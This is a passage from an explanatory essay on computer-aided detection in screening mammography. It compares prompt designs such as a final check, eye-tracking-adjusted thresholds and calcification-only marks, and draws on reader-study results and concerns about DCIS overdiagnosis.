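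A version for region queries could withhold the tags and keep only the final check. Readers would still know the check was coming and might search less carefully, as Du-Crow's non-experts did when they expected CAD to follow. The check would also take time. The German radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations the software rated highly suspicious, though these were probably harder to begin with.

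Eye tracking could make the check more selective, since it can distinguish a place the reader never looked at from one they studied and dismissed. In *Exploring the potential of context-sensitive CADe in screening mammography* (2010), six radiologists read 20 mammograms while wearing an eye tracker. Afterwards, the researchers varied the software's threshold across each image according to where the radiologist had looked and what they had reported. With one fixed threshold, the software detected 85.7% of malignant masses at 3.15 false marks per image. With the adjusted thresholds, it detected 85.7% to 100%, depending on the radiologist, at 0.35 to 0.40 false marks per image.

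Adding the more selective marks after the reading would barely affect the first search. But the radiologists in this experiment never saw those marks, so the experiment shows only that the software could have produced a better list. The set was also very small, and a clinic would need an eye tracker at every workstation.

### Automatic marks for a few findings

Another option is to mark a few high-confidence regions automatically and show results for other regions only when the reader queries them, as early versions of Transpara did. No reader study has tested those automatic marks separately from the rest of the product.

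A strict threshold keeps false marks rare, but it also favours obvious cancers, which readers are more likely to find for themselves. The results of Ciatto and colleagues suggest that this difference can be large. But the German alerts led to the detection of cancers in examinations that at least one radiologist had first judged normal, so readers can still miss or dismiss a lesion with a high score.

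If the marks appear from the start, the reader judges the images less independently than with a final check. A clinic could prevent much of this by hiding the marks until the reader has finished, which would make the design almost the same as a final check.

The software could instead mark calcifications automatically, since early CAD detected them best, and show its findings on masses only when the reader queries a location. Readers would keep more of their independence because they would search for masses without mass marks, although the calcification marks could still distract them. No reader study appears to have tested this combination, and the 2010 click counts cover only masses.

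Detecting more calcifications may not benefit every patient. Many calcifications turn out to be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. In the German study, 61 of the 204 cancers found after an alert (30%) were DCIS, compared with 20% of all cancers in the group that used the software. Eisemann and colleagues warn that some of the women with DCIS may receive treatment they do not need.

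Prompting only calcifications would also not help with a mass that the reader never notices. In a programme with double reading, the second radiologist offers some protection. If two radiologists each independently left 12.2% of cancers unqueried, 1.5% of cancers would go unqueried by both. In practice the figure would be higher, because a faint mass that one radiologist overlooks is more likely than most to be overlooked by the other.
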